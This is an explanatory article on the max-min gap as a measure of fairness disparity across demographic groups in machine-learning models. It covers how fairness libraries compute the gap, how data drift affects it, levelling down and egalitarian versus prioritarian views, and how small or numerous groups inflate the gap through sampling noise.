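# Max-min gaps across groups as a measure of fairness disparity over time

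## Group metrics, summary measures and drift

The max-min gap measures how unevenly a machine-learning model performs across demographic groups. An analyst computes a metric, such as accuracy, for each group and subtracts the lowest value from the highest. Statisticians call this the range. Several open-source fairness libraries calculate it, and an organisation can recompute it every month or quarter while a model is in use and plot the results over time. The meaning of a rise or fall depends on the metric and on how the data have changed.

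### Four metrics from one table

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, positive and negative. A hiring model might predict which applicants are suitable for an interview. Once it is known which applicants were suitable, each one can be counted in one of the four cells of a confusion table. A true positive is a suitable applicant the model selected, and a false negative is a suitable applicant it passed over. A false positive is an unsuitable applicant it selected, and a true negative is an unsuitable applicant it passed over.

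Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the guide to an open-source Python library for assessing fairness, uses a toy data set of 18 cases in three groups, a, b and c. If the cases are job applicants, sorting them by group and outcome gives this table:

| Group | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Selection rate | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate |
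|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| b | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| c | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The selection rate is the share of all applicants in a group whom the model selects, which is 3/4 in group a. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. The true positive rate, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of suitable applicants whom the model selects. The false positive rate, which equals one minus the specificity, is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the model selects. Each of these is a base metric, which the analyst computes separately for every group. The table also contains each group's prevalence, the share of its members whose true outcome is positive, which is 2/4 in group a, 5/6 in group b and 5/8 in group c.

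Demographic parity holds when all groups have the same selection rate. Equalized odds holds when they have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, while equal opportunity requires only the same true positive rate. The choice of criterion matters even in 18 cases. The model selects half of group b and half of group c, so demographic parity holds between those two, but it wrongly selects two of the three unsuitable applicants in c and none in b. Selection rates ignore true outcomes, whereas true and false positive rates depend on them and are therefore only as reliable as the records. Fairlearn cautions that where historical bias has shaped the data, the original labels may have little value.

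### One number for many groups

A person can read a table of four metrics for three groups, but Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) point out in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that this stops working as the number of groups grows. They show bar charts of accuracy for three hypothetical spam classifiers, broken down by the writer's age and the text's language, and ask the reader which classifier to choose and which has the smallest disparities by age. This is hard to judge from the bars alone, and a team that trains neural networks may have hundreds or thousands of candidate models to compare. Monitoring also adds to the number of values, since monthly reports on four base metrics for ten groups produce 960 values in two years.

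A summary measure turns the base metrics of all groups into one number. Lum and colleagues call it a "meta-metric", because it is a metric computed on a list of other metrics. Write M₁, M₂, …, Mₖ for the values of one base metric in k groups. The max-min gap is then

G = max(M₁, M₂, …, Mₖ) − min(M₁, M₂, …, Mₖ)

For the toy applicants, the gap is 0.25 in selection rate, 0.42 in accuracy, 0.20 in true positive rate and 1.00 in false positive rate. The extreme groups, those with the highest and lowest values, are b and a for accuracy but b and c for true positive rate. A report of a model's "fairness gap" is therefore close to uninterpretable unless it names the base metric. With only two groups, G is the absolute difference between their values.

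The word "bias" has two unrelated meanings here. In most fairness writing, a biased model is one that performs worse for some groups than for others. In statistics, bias is the average difference between an estimate and the true value, which is the value that unlimited data would give. An audit can therefore produce a statistically biased estimate even for a model that treats every group alike. To keep the two meanings separate, Lum and colleagues call differences between groups "performance disparities." They need the distinction because the summary measures they examined, including the max-min gap, are too high on average when sampling noise spreads the group values apart. They warn that a developer who believes an inflated figure may retrain the model under fairness constraints and end up with one that performs worse for every group.

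### How software computes the gap

Fairlearn's demographic parity difference function returns the largest group selection rate minus the smallest, so zero means all groups have the same rate. It returns 0.25 for the 18 applicants.

Equalized odds concerns both true positive rates and false positive rates. According to the current documentation, Fairlearn computes the max-min gap in each, then returns the larger gap by default or the mean of the two if the user asks for it. For the toy data the gaps are 0.20 and 1.00, so the equalized odds difference is 1.00 by default and 0.60 with averaging. *Equalized odds*, from the R package yardstick, takes the larger of the ranges in sensitivity and specificity, which gives the same result as Fairlearn's default because specificity is one minus the false positive rate.

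If a time series plots the larger gap under a single label, one month's figure may come from true positive rates and the next month's from false positive rates, with different groups at the extremes. An analyst who stores both component gaps can see when this happens.

For any other base metric, Fairlearn has MetricFrame, whose "difference" method subtracts the group minimum from the group maximum. With the setting "to_overall", the method instead returns the largest absolute difference between a group's value and the value for the whole data set. The toy model selects 10 of the 18 applicants, or 0.56, and group a's rate is farthest from that, so this setting gives 0.19, while the max-min gap is 0.25. The function for demographic parity accepts the same setting, so two dashboards can show different numbers under the same name.

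Ignite, a library of training and evaluation tools for the neural-network framework PyTorch, added its own max-min gap metric, *SubgroupDifference*, in release 0.5.4. It wraps any base metric and returns the maximum minus the minimum over all non-empty subgroups, or raises an error if fewer than two subgroups have appeared. Excluding empty subgroups is sensible, but if a group has no cases in a given month, that month's gap covers fewer groups than the gaps for neighbouring months.

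A group can also have cases but no usable rate. Its false positive rate, for example, is zero divided by zero if none of its cases are truly negative. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, discuss this problem for rare classes that vanish from short time windows, and note that the common conventions of filling in 0 or 1 create artificial steps in monitoring dashboards. Splitting the data by group makes empty denominators more likely. In the toy data, group b has only one unsuitable applicant. Without that applicant, the gap in false positive rates stays at 1.00 if the software fills in 0 but falls to 0.33 if it fills in 1.

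### Three kinds of drift

Drift is change over time in the data that a model meets, or in the relation between its inputs and the outcomes it predicts. Let X stand for the inputs and Y for the true outcome. Their joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

P(Y | X) is the probability of an outcome given the inputs. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that predict students' performance, classifies drift by the factor that changes.

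In covariate drift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency-department visits in Western Australia from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on visits from 2018 to 2023. In all but one quarter, the mix of patients' presenting complaints differed from the training mix by more than the usual threshold for a high degree of instability.

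Prevalence drift, also called label shift or prior probability shift, is a change in the outcome rate, P(Y), while P(X | Y), the distribution of inputs among people with a given outcome, stays the same. Faust, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, give the example of influenza, which becomes more common every season although its causes remain constant.

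The base metrics respond differently to a change of this kind. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, sets out why true and false positive rates stay fixed under pure prevalence drift: if people with a given outcome look the same as before, a fixed classifier selects the same share of them. Accuracy and selection rate mix positive and negative cases in proportion to the prevalence p:

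accuracy = p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − false positive rate)

selection rate = p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate)

A classifier with a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.10 has an accuracy of 0.75 and a selection rate of 0.35 when prevalence is 0.50. If prevalence falls to 0.20, its accuracy rises to 0.84 and its selection rate falls to 0.20, although it distinguishes the two classes exactly as well as before. Prati and de Faria warn that such changes can set off false alarms in systems that monitor models for deterioration.

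Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), so that the same inputs now go with different outcomes. Faust and colleagues give the example of hospital models during the COVID-19 pandemic, when complications of the disease brought in more high-risk patients, people with milder illness stayed away, and the old relation between a model's inputs and hospital admissions no longer held. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls this perhaps the hardest drift to adapt to, since supervised models are trained to estimate P(Y | X). Williams and colleagues use "concept drift" more broadly for the effect of changing inputs on a model's performance, which could come from any of the three types of drift defined above.

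Real cases usually involve more than one type of drift. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, followed a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate the risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. Between 2017 and 2021, the prevalence of these outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, and 19 input variables shifted markedly. At the Mayo Clinic, Faust and colleagues noticed that troponin blood tests were slowly disappearing from a model's inputs because the clinic had adopted a new laboratory code that the model did not recognise. They class this as covariate shift, but strictly the relation between inputs and outcomes changed as well, since "no troponin test" now covered patients who had had one.

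Any of these changes can affect one group more than another. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey, adds two types that involve the groups directly. In demographic shift, some groups become more or less common. This by itself doesn't change the true value of the metric for each group, but it does change the number of cases used to estimate it. In dependence shift, the link between group and outcome changes, as when prevalence falls in one group and stays the same in the others.

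Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, use the term "fairness drift" for changes in group disparities after a model is deployed. They name model updates and unequal drift across groups as causes. A retrained or recalibrated model can produce different gaps on the same data.

### Size, change and unequal shifts

People who track a max-min gap may want to know how large it is now, how it has changed, or whether the groups have shifted by different amounts. These questions need different calculations, and an answer to one can mislead about another. Suppose a model's accuracy in three groups starts as in the table below and then develops in one of two ways:

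| | At the start | All groups decline | Groups trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Group b | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Group c | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Max-min gap | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Change in the gap | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gap in shifts | – | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The max-min gap is computed from the group values at a single date. Here it is always 0.10, so its change between the two dates is zero in both cases. The gap in shifts measures whether groups have changed by different amounts. To find it, the analyst computes each group's change and subtracts the lowest change from the highest. The result is zero when every group loses ten points, and 0.20 when group a loses ten points and group c gains ten. In the second case, groups a and c reverse order, but a plot of the max-min gap would show a flat line.

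A shift measure, which measures how far one group has moved, can also be a distance between distributions, such as the distance between a group's inputs this year and last year. An analyst can calculate this without true outcomes. Faust and colleagues had no record of outcomes to check predictions against at the Mayo Clinic, so they monitored the distributions of inputs and predicted probabilities.

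## What the max-min gap measures and what it ignores

### A limit on every pair

The max-min gap equals the largest difference between any two groups. Take groups i and j, with values Mᵢ and Mⱼ. Mᵢ is at most the maximum and Mⱼ is at least the minimum, so Mᵢ − Mⱼ cannot exceed G, and for the two extreme groups it is exactly G. An equivalent formula is therefore

G = the maximum of |Mᵢ − Mⱼ| over all pairs of groups

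*APFEx* (2025), on classifiers that are fair to combinations of attributes such as sex and race, uses this pairwise version.

If the max-min gap is below some limit, every pair of groups differs by less than that limit. Ten groups form 45 pairs, and if the gap in accuracy is 0.04, no pair differs by more than four percentage points. Real systems almost never achieve exact equality, so *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) counts groups as approximately equal if the gap G is below a chosen threshold t.

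The guarantee doesn't depend on a reference group. An analyst who compares every group with the largest one has to justify that choice and learns less from the result. If the reference group has an accuracy of 0.85 and two other groups have 0.80 and 0.90, each differs from the reference by only 0.05, but they differ from each other by 0.10.

The max-min gap also prevents a large difference between groups from being hidden by an average. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) notes that the maximum and mean differences over pairs of groups are both natural extensions of the two-group difference, but can rank models differently. Suppose one model has an accuracy of 0.90 in nine groups and 0.80 in the tenth, while another has 0.90 in five groups and 0.84 in the other five. The mean difference over the 45 pairs is 0.020 for the first model and 0.033 for the second, so the mean favours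 the first model even though it serves one group badly. The max-min gaps are 0.10 and 0.06, which favour the second.

The gap also keeps the units of the base metric. A gap of 0.08 in accuracy means eight more errors per hundred cases in the worst group than in the best. The variance of four accuracies with that gap might be 0.0016, which few readers could translate into errors. Lum and colleagues warn that when a summary measure is on a small scale, different situations are hard to tell apart and disparities may go undetected.

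### Different profiles with the same gap

Because the formula uses only the highest and lowest values, the groups in between can have any values in that range without affecting the result. The two models in this table have the same gap:

| | Group a | Group b | Group c | Group d | Max-min gap | Mean of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group ahead | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
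| One group behind | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.88 |

With 1,000 cases in each group, bringing every group up to 0.90 would prevent 240 errors in the upper row and 80 in the lower one. The remedies would probably differ too. If one group lags, an engineer might look for a problem specific to that group's data, but if three lag, the model may have been fitted mainly to the fourth. The mean difference over pairs doesn't distinguish these cases either, since it is 0.04 in both rows.

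In *Sum of Group Error Differences*, Elobaid, Ramoly and colleagues (2024) criticize measures used in biometric verification for overlooking groups between the best and the worst. Biometric verification systems decide whether two samples, such as two face images, come from the same person. A false match occurs when the system accepts samples from different people. They test fairness measures on simulated data in which one group's false match rate is up to 50 times that of the others, and on data in which several groups are disadvantaged to different degrees. If six groups have a false match rate of r and a seventh has 50r, the max-min gap is 49r. The gap is also 49r if the seven groups have rates of r, 2r, 3r, 5r, 10r, 20r and 50r, although six groups now do worse than the best one.

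Group size has no effect on the formula either. If a model's accuracy is 0.90 for one group and 0.70 for another, the gap is 0.20 whether the second group has 1,000 members or 50,000, though the lower accuracy causes 200 extra errors in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Some fairness measures multiply each group's disparity by its size, but Molina and Loiseau (2022) object in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* that this permits very unfair treatment of tiny groups. Those groups are often the ones that most need protection, which is a good reason to leave size out.

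Molina and Loiseau also write that, with very many subgroups, it may be useless to guarantee fairness for every one of them regardless of how many people this affects. They propose a compromise that amounts to drawing two people at random from those who received the same prediction and comparing their groups. A classifier passes if the disparity exceeds a limit ε with a probability of at most δ. When δ is zero, this is again a limit on the worst pair of groups. A larger δ allows exceptions for small groups, which the max-min gap does not.

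The gap also ignores the overall level of performance. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) compares a model whose true positive rates are 0.50 in the worst group and 0.60 in the best with one whose rates are 0.65 and 0.95. The second model is better for both groups, but its gap is 0.30, against 0.10 for the first. The paper uses the example to criticise differential fairness, which uses the logarithm of the ratio between the best and worst groups and also favours the first model. A gap can also be small because the rates are low. Rates of 0.01 and 0.02 give a gap of only 0.01, although one is twice the other.

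Finally, the gap doesn't depend on which group has which value, which is why it stayed flat in the earlier example of groups trading places. It also ignores whether the group with the lowest value has long received worse service in the field. Nor does it show whether a high value is desirable. The same gap in selection rates favours the group with the higher rate in hiring and the group with the lower rate in tax audits.

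### Why splitting a group cannot reduce the gap

The max-min gap depends on how the analyst divides people into groups. If the base metric is an average, splitting a group into smaller ones, such as "women" into "younger women" and "older women", cannot reduce the gap.

Suppose that a parent group P consists of m subgroups with values M₁, …, Mₘ, and that wⱼ is subgroup j's share of the cases that the metric counts. For accuracy and selection rate these are all the cases in P, and for the true positive rate they are the truly positive ones. The shares add up to 1, and

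M_P = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + wₘMₘ

If a group P's value, M_P, is a weighted mean of its subgroups' values, splitting P into those subgroups either leaves the max-min gap the same or widens it. At least one subgroup must have a value of M_P or more, and at least one must have a value of M_P or less. So if P had the highest or lowest value before the split, some subgroup is now at least as extreme. If another group had it, that group is still on the list. This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for observed rates as well as true values.

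*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) contains a proof of this kind for differential fairness, and the same steps work for differences. It also gives a worked example with admissions to a fictional university, using numbers adapted from a study of kidney-stone treatments:

| | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (0.93) | 234 of 270 (0.87) | 315 of 357 (0.88) |
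| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (0.73) | 55 of 80 (0.69) | 247 of 343 (0.72) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (0.78) | 289 of 350 (0.83) | |

The gap in admission rates is 0.05 between genders and 0.16 between races, but 0.24 across the four combinations of gender and race. The data are also an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within every subgroup reverses in the total. Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race, but gender B has the higher rate overall because 77% of its applicants belong to race 1, where most people get in, compared with 25% of gender A's. Even with such a reversal, the gap across the combinations is at least as large as the gap between genders or the gap between races.

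This is useful for intersectional analysis, which examines combinations of attributes as well as each attribute separately. Ten attributes with two values each define 1,024 complete combinations, or 59,048 groups including those that leave some attributes open, such as "women" or "women over 50". If the gap across the 1,024 combinations is below a limit, the gap for any subset of the attributes, including each one alone, is also below it and doesn't need a separate check.

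The guarantee does not hold in reverse, because the gap across combinations of attributes can be large even when the gap for each attribute is small. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.90 for younger women and older men, and 0.70 for older women and younger men, with equal numbers in all four groups. Women, men, younger people and older people then all have an average accuracy of 0.80. The gaps by sex and by age are both zero, but the gap across the combinations is 0.20, which an audit that looks at one attribute at a time would miss.

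Max-min gaps over different groupings are not comparable. If a team breaks its results down by sex until June and by sex and age from July, the July gap will be at least as large as the gap by sex alone would have been, even if the model has not changed. A chart of the gap over time needs either a fixed grouping or earlier months recalculated with the new one.

A larger gap after groups are split into subgroups isn't always evidence of more unfair treatment. Fairlearn's guide describes the 1973 graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where men were more likely to be accepted than women, but women tended to apply to more competitive departments. Only four of 85 departments showed bias against women, and six showed bias against men. Splitting men and women by department could widen the gap but not narrow it. The highest and lowest acceptance rates might well belong to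 men in an easy department and women in a hard one, and the gap between them would reflect the departments more than gender. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* suggests measuring disparity within each department and reporting the largest result.

The proof fails for metrics that are not averages over individual cases, such as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose one subgroup has a positive case with a score of 0.9 and a negative case with 0.7, and another has a positive case with 0.5 and a negative case with 0.3. Each subgroup has an AUC of 1, but together they have an AUC of 0.75, because the second subgroup's positive case scores below the first subgroup's negative case. If every other group also has an AUC of 1, splitting the combined group into these subgroups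 reduces the gap from 0.25 to zero.

### Levelling down

A gap can close because the worst-off group improves or because the best-off group gets worse. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that much work on fair machine learning fails to distinguish these cases and often produces the second. They call it levelling down when a method reduces a disparity by making a group worse off without helping anyone else.

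Their main example is a system for predicting lung cancer risk that has a lower true positive rate for Black patients than for white patients. Suppose the rates are 0.65 and 0.80. The developers first relabel some uncertain "low risk" predictions for Black patients as "high risk". This causes some unnecessary scans but raises the rate for Black patients to 0.72. Going further would reduce accuracy more than the developers are willing to accept. They can remove the remaining gap of 0.08 by relabelling some white patients as "low risk" until that group's rate is also 0.72. The system then misses eight more cancers per hundred white patients who will develop the disease, and no Black patient benefits. Measured by the gap, this harmful step is a slightly larger improvement than the helpful one, because it removes 0.08 rather than 0.07.

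Ordinary methods for enforcing fairness tend in this direction because equality alone doesn't fix the level. Demographic parity holds if a model selects everyone, no one, or any equal share of each group. Developers usually choose the most accurate model among those that are equal enough. Changing the least confident predictions reduces accuracy the least, and every group has some, so the most accurate way to reach equality is to raise the worse-off group's rate and lower the better-off group's rate until they meet.

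Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the example code from Fairlearn's quick-start guide on a standard income data set, with slightly larger decision trees. They enforced equal selection rates, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates in turn, and each time the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's rate fell. The advantaged group's loss might have been necessary for the other group's gain, in which case it wouldn't show levelling down. But when they instead required a minimum selection rate for every group, women's rate rose to match men's while men's stayed the same. Parity therefore didn't require lowering men's rate, though lowering it lost less accuracy.

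Maheshwari and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise smiling faces and compared false positive rates across combinations of four attributes, including sex and age. Without any fairness method, the rate was 0.08 in the best group and 0.36 in the worst. With FairGrad, which reweights groups during training, the rates were 0.14 and 0.39. Both rates got worse, but the gap fell from 0.28 to 0.25, and differential fairness also improved slightly. These figures are averages of five runs. The increase in the best group is clear, but the increase in the worst group is small compared with the variation between runs.

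On another of their data sets, where the task was to infer people's numeracy from written answers, adversarial training lowered the true positive rate from 0.87 to 0.81 in the best group and from 0.61 to 0.55 in the worst, so the gap stayed at 0.26. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates over the whole data set, rose from 0.68 to 0.70. These differences are also close to the variation between runs, but they illustrate why nobody may notice such a decline. With many groups, most people are in neither the best nor the worst, so overall performance can hold steady while both of those groups get worse.

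### Equality and priority

The levelling-down objection comes from political philosophy, where Derek Parfit and others used it against egalitarianism, the view that equality is valuable in itself. On that view, taking something from the better off and giving it to nobody makes the world better in at least one respect. Critics find this hard to accept because it benefits no one.

Parfit contrasted equality with priority. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how other people are doing. This gives them a reason to help the worst-off group first but no reason to harm the best-off one. Of the two models, a strict egalitarian, who cares only about equality, prefers the one with true positive rates of 0.50 and 0.60, while a prioritarian prefers the one with rates of 0.65 and 0.95. Choosing the model with the smaller max-min gap always gives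 the same result as strict egalitarianism.

Hertweck and colleagues describe a case where preferring the smaller gap is disastrous. Ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but only forty units are available. If everyone gets four units, the gap is zero and everyone dies. Giving five units each to eight people saves them, but it makes the gap as large as it can be without giving anyone more than they need. A sufficientarian, who wants as many people as possible to have enough, would accept this inequality.

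Few philosophers are strict egalitarians, however. Most who value equality also value welfare, so they can say that levelling down is an improvement in one respect but a mistake overall. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that the levelling-down objection may fail against these pluralists. But they argue that developers who measure only disparities end up acting like strict egalitarians without having chosen to, which they call "strict egalitarianism by default".

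They also discuss cases in which levelling down has served equality. A county in Oregon once stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled whether same-sex couples could marry, and many gay and lesbian people saw this as support. In contrast, when Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than desegregate them, access became equal, but the closure expressed contempt for Black residents. Both decisions reduced the gap in access to zero, so the gap alone can't distinguish between them.

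Whether the groups are competing for something scarce also matters. If an employer has a fixed number of interviews to offer, one group's selection rate can rise only if another's falls, so one group's loss benefits the other. But detecting a white patient's cancer takes nothing away from a Black patient, so lowering the true positive rate for white patients is much harder to defend.

Defenders of the gap can answer that it was only ever meant to be part of an assessment. Mittelstadt and colleagues themselves call such measures a helpful warning when people use them "solely for diagnostic purposes". Hertweck and colleagues give this answer a theoretical basis. They argue that because no real system distributes benefits perfectly, we should check both how far individuals fall short of the ideal and whether the shortfalls affect some groups more than others. Group gaps measure only the second.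 For example, a bank that grants loans by tossing a coin will have nearly equal approval rates in all large groups while treating individual applicants arbitrarily. But if 95% of people have enough of some good and the remaining 5% all belong to one group, the gap reveals a problem that the average hides.

This defence is convincing when the gap appears next to the group values, which show which group is doing badly and how badly. It is less convincing when the gap appears alone, as Mittelstadt and colleagues say is common, or when a team uses it to choose between models. Setting a minimum for the worst group's performance would rule out some of the bad choices. A deployed model's gap can also narrow when nobody is trying to reduce it, just because performance for the best group declines.

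## How the number of groups and small groups inflate the gap

Analysts almost always have to estimate a group's true accuracy from a sample of cases. By chance, some groups' estimates are too high and others too low, and the max-min gap is the difference between the highest and lowest estimates. The gap in a sample is therefore larger, on average, than the true gap, and even a model that performs equally well for every group will show a gap.

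### Why the sample gap is too large on average

Let M₁, …, M_K be the true values of a base metric in K groups, and M̂₁, …, M̂_K the estimates from a sample. Suppose each estimate is right on average, so that E[M̂ᵢ] = Mᵢ, where E stands for the average over many samples. Let b be the group with the highest true value. The highest estimate may belong to b or to some other group, but it is never lower than b's own estimate. Hence

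E[max M̂] ≥ E[M̂_b] = M_b = max M

The same argument, applied to the group with the lowest true value, shows that the lowest estimate is, on average, no higher than the true minimum. The sample gap Ĝ = max M̂ − min M̂ is therefore at least as large as the true gap G on average. This holds for any kind of noise, whether or not the groups' errors are independent. The excess disappears only if the groups with the highest and lowest true values also have the highest and lowest estimates in every sample.

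There is also an upper limit on the excess. Write each estimate as the true value plus an error, M̂ᵢ = Mᵢ + eᵢ. No estimate can exceed the highest true value plus the largest error, and none can fall below the lowest true value plus the smallest error. So

Ĝ ≤ G + (max e − min e)

The term in brackets is the gap that the same errors would produce if all groups had the same true value, and its average is the expected gap under equality. The average sample gap therefore lies between G and G plus this expected gap.

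The excess reaches this limit when the groups are truly equal, because chance alone then determines which groups have the highest and lowest estimates. If one group is far above the others and another far below, chance rarely changes which groups are highest and lowest, and their errors average out to zero. The table shows this for two groups whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value). All values are in units of that standard error.

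| True gap | Average sample gap | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

With more groups, the sample gap can still overstate the true gap even when the true gap is large. Suppose five groups of 500 people have a true accuracy of 0.75 and five others of the same size have 0.85. The true gap is 0.10, but the sample gap averages about 0.14, because sampling error usually puts the lowest of the first five below 0.75 and the highest of the other five above 0.85.

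Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured this effect for the lowest-scoring group. They tested various language-model prompts on three text-classification tasks with about 400 or 500 examples per group, then resampled the test data 4,000 times to see how stable the worst group was. For online comments grouped by the identity they mention, the worst group under a typical prompt remained the worst in only 47% of resamples, and the lowest balanced accuracy was 0.013 too low. For comments in six languages, the worst group remained the worst in 93% of resamples, and the error was only 0.0006. The groups were of similar size in both tasks, so the difference came mainly from how close the lowest groups' scores were to each other.

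### The expected gap under equality

If all K groups have the same true value and the same number of people, the expected gap under equality has a simple formula. For a rate such as accuracy, with true value p and n people per group, the standard error is

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Unless n is very small or p is close to 0 or 1, the errors are approximately normal. Each estimate is then p + σZᵢ, where the Zᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The common value p cancels when the analyst subtracts the lowest estimate from the highest, which leaves

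E[Ĝ] = σ × d_K, where d_K = E[max Z − min Z]

The constant d_K depends only on the number of groups. To find it, let Φ(z) be the probability that one draw is below z, and φ(z) the corresponding density. The largest of K draws is below z only if all K are, which has probability Φ(z)^K. The derivative of this is the density of the largest draw, K φ(z) Φ(z)^(K−1), so the largest draw has an average of

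K ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(K−1) dz

The normal distribution is symmetric, so the average smallest draw is the negative of the average largest draw, and d_K is twice this integral. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, give the integral as 0.564, 0.846, 1.029 and 1.163 for two to five groups, so d_K is 1.13 for two groups and 2.33 for five. Numerical integration gives a d_K of 3.08 for 10 groups, 3.74 for 20 and 5.02 for 100.

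The English statistician L. H. C. Tippett published a table of these constants in 1925, for sample sizes from 2 to 1,000, in a paper on the extremes and range of normal samples. Quality control engineers still use them to convert the range of a few measurements into an estimate of how much a process varies.

Suppose an auditor has 5,000 people and divides them into equal groups, and the model's true accuracy is 0.8 in every group. The true gap is then zero, and these are the average sample gaps:

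| Groups | People per group | Standard error | Constant d_K | Expected gap under equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.008 | 1.13 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 2.33 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.018 | 3.08 | 0.055 |
| 20 | 250 | 0.025 | 3.74 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.057 | 5.02 | 0.28 |

With two groups, the noise is negligible for most purposes. With ten groups, a rule that flags any gap above 0.05 would flag this model more often than not, even though its true accuracy is the same for every group. With 100 groups, the measured accuracies would typically range from about 0.66 to 0.94.

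Octadion and colleagues found this effect in experiments with real images. They studied conformal prediction, in which a classifier returns a set of possible labels, and the developer sets a threshold so that the set contains the correct label in, for example, 90% of cases. With a separate threshold for each of four groups, the share of sets containing the correct label averaged 0.902 across the groups, but the lowest group's share averaged only 0.873. Noise explains nearly all of this shortfall. In the experiments, the lowest share averaged 0.866 for bird photographs and 0.880 for celebrity portraits. When Octadion and colleagues simulated a method that works exactly as intended in every group, the lowest share still averaged only 0.870 and 0.885, respectively.

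### More groups and fewer people in each

Dividing a fixed sample into more groups increases the gap for two reasons. There are more estimates, so the most extreme ones are farther apart, and each estimate rests on fewer people, so all of them are noisier. The expected gap under equality shows how much each contributes:

| | 1,000 people per group | 50 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 groups | 0.029 | 0.13 |
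| 100 groups | 0.063 | 0.28 |

Going from 5 groups to 100 while keeping 1,000 people in each roughly doubles the expected gap. Keeping 5 groups but reducing each to 50 people multiplies it by about 4.5. If an auditor takes the original 5,000 people and splits them into 100 groups of 50, the gap grows almost tenfold, and the smaller group size contributes more to that growth than the larger number of groups.

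The number of groups matters less because the extremes of a normal sample spread slowly. *Assessing One-Dimensional Cluster Stability by Extreme-Point Trimming* (2025) derives the standard result that the expected maximum of n draws grows roughly like √(2 ln n). Doubling the number of groups from 50 to 100 raises d_K only from 4.50 to 5.02. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expression to show that the accuracy of the worst group should fall as the number of groups grows. The expression describes the growth well but gives values that are too high for realistic numbers of groups. For 100 groups, it puts the expected maximum at 3.03 standard errors above the mean, but the correct figure is 2.51. An auditor who used it as a noise allowance would therefore dismiss some real gaps.

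Group size has a stronger effect. The standard error is proportional to 1/√n, so halving the size of every group raises the expected gap by 41%. Marchenko and Somov isolated this effect by randomly dividing the same 4,991 test examples into one to ten groups. Random groups have no real differences between them, and the predictions stayed the same, but the confidence intervals for changes in worst-group performance widened roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of groups. Of 22 optimized prompts, 17 were significantly better than the original on the undivided test set, but none were with ten random groups.

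How much small groups inflate the gap depends on the number of cases that the base metric counts, which can be far smaller than the number of people. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of audits of medical risk models, points out that the true positive rate uses only patients who have the disease. Suppose ten groups have 500 patients each and 5% of them have the disease. Each group's accuracy is computed from 500 cases, but its true positive rate is computed from only 25. If both rates are truly 0.8 in every group, the expected gap is 0.055 in accuracy and 0.25 in true positive rate. A dashboard that plots the two gaps side by side would seem to show that the model has a serious problem with missed cases.

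Roy and colleagues also tested how well a gap's size indicates the strength of the evidence for it. They simulated patients for 16 diseases and compared groups by 15 characteristics, such as income and insurance. For each characteristic, they counted the diseases in which the gap in equalized odds was statistically significant. This count had a rank correlation of only 0.56 with the size of the gap, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Dividing each gap by the smallest gap detectable with groups of those sizes raised the correlation to 0.78. The data are synthetic, so the exact figures are weak evidence about real hospitals, but the improvement would be expected if many of the large gaps came from small groups.

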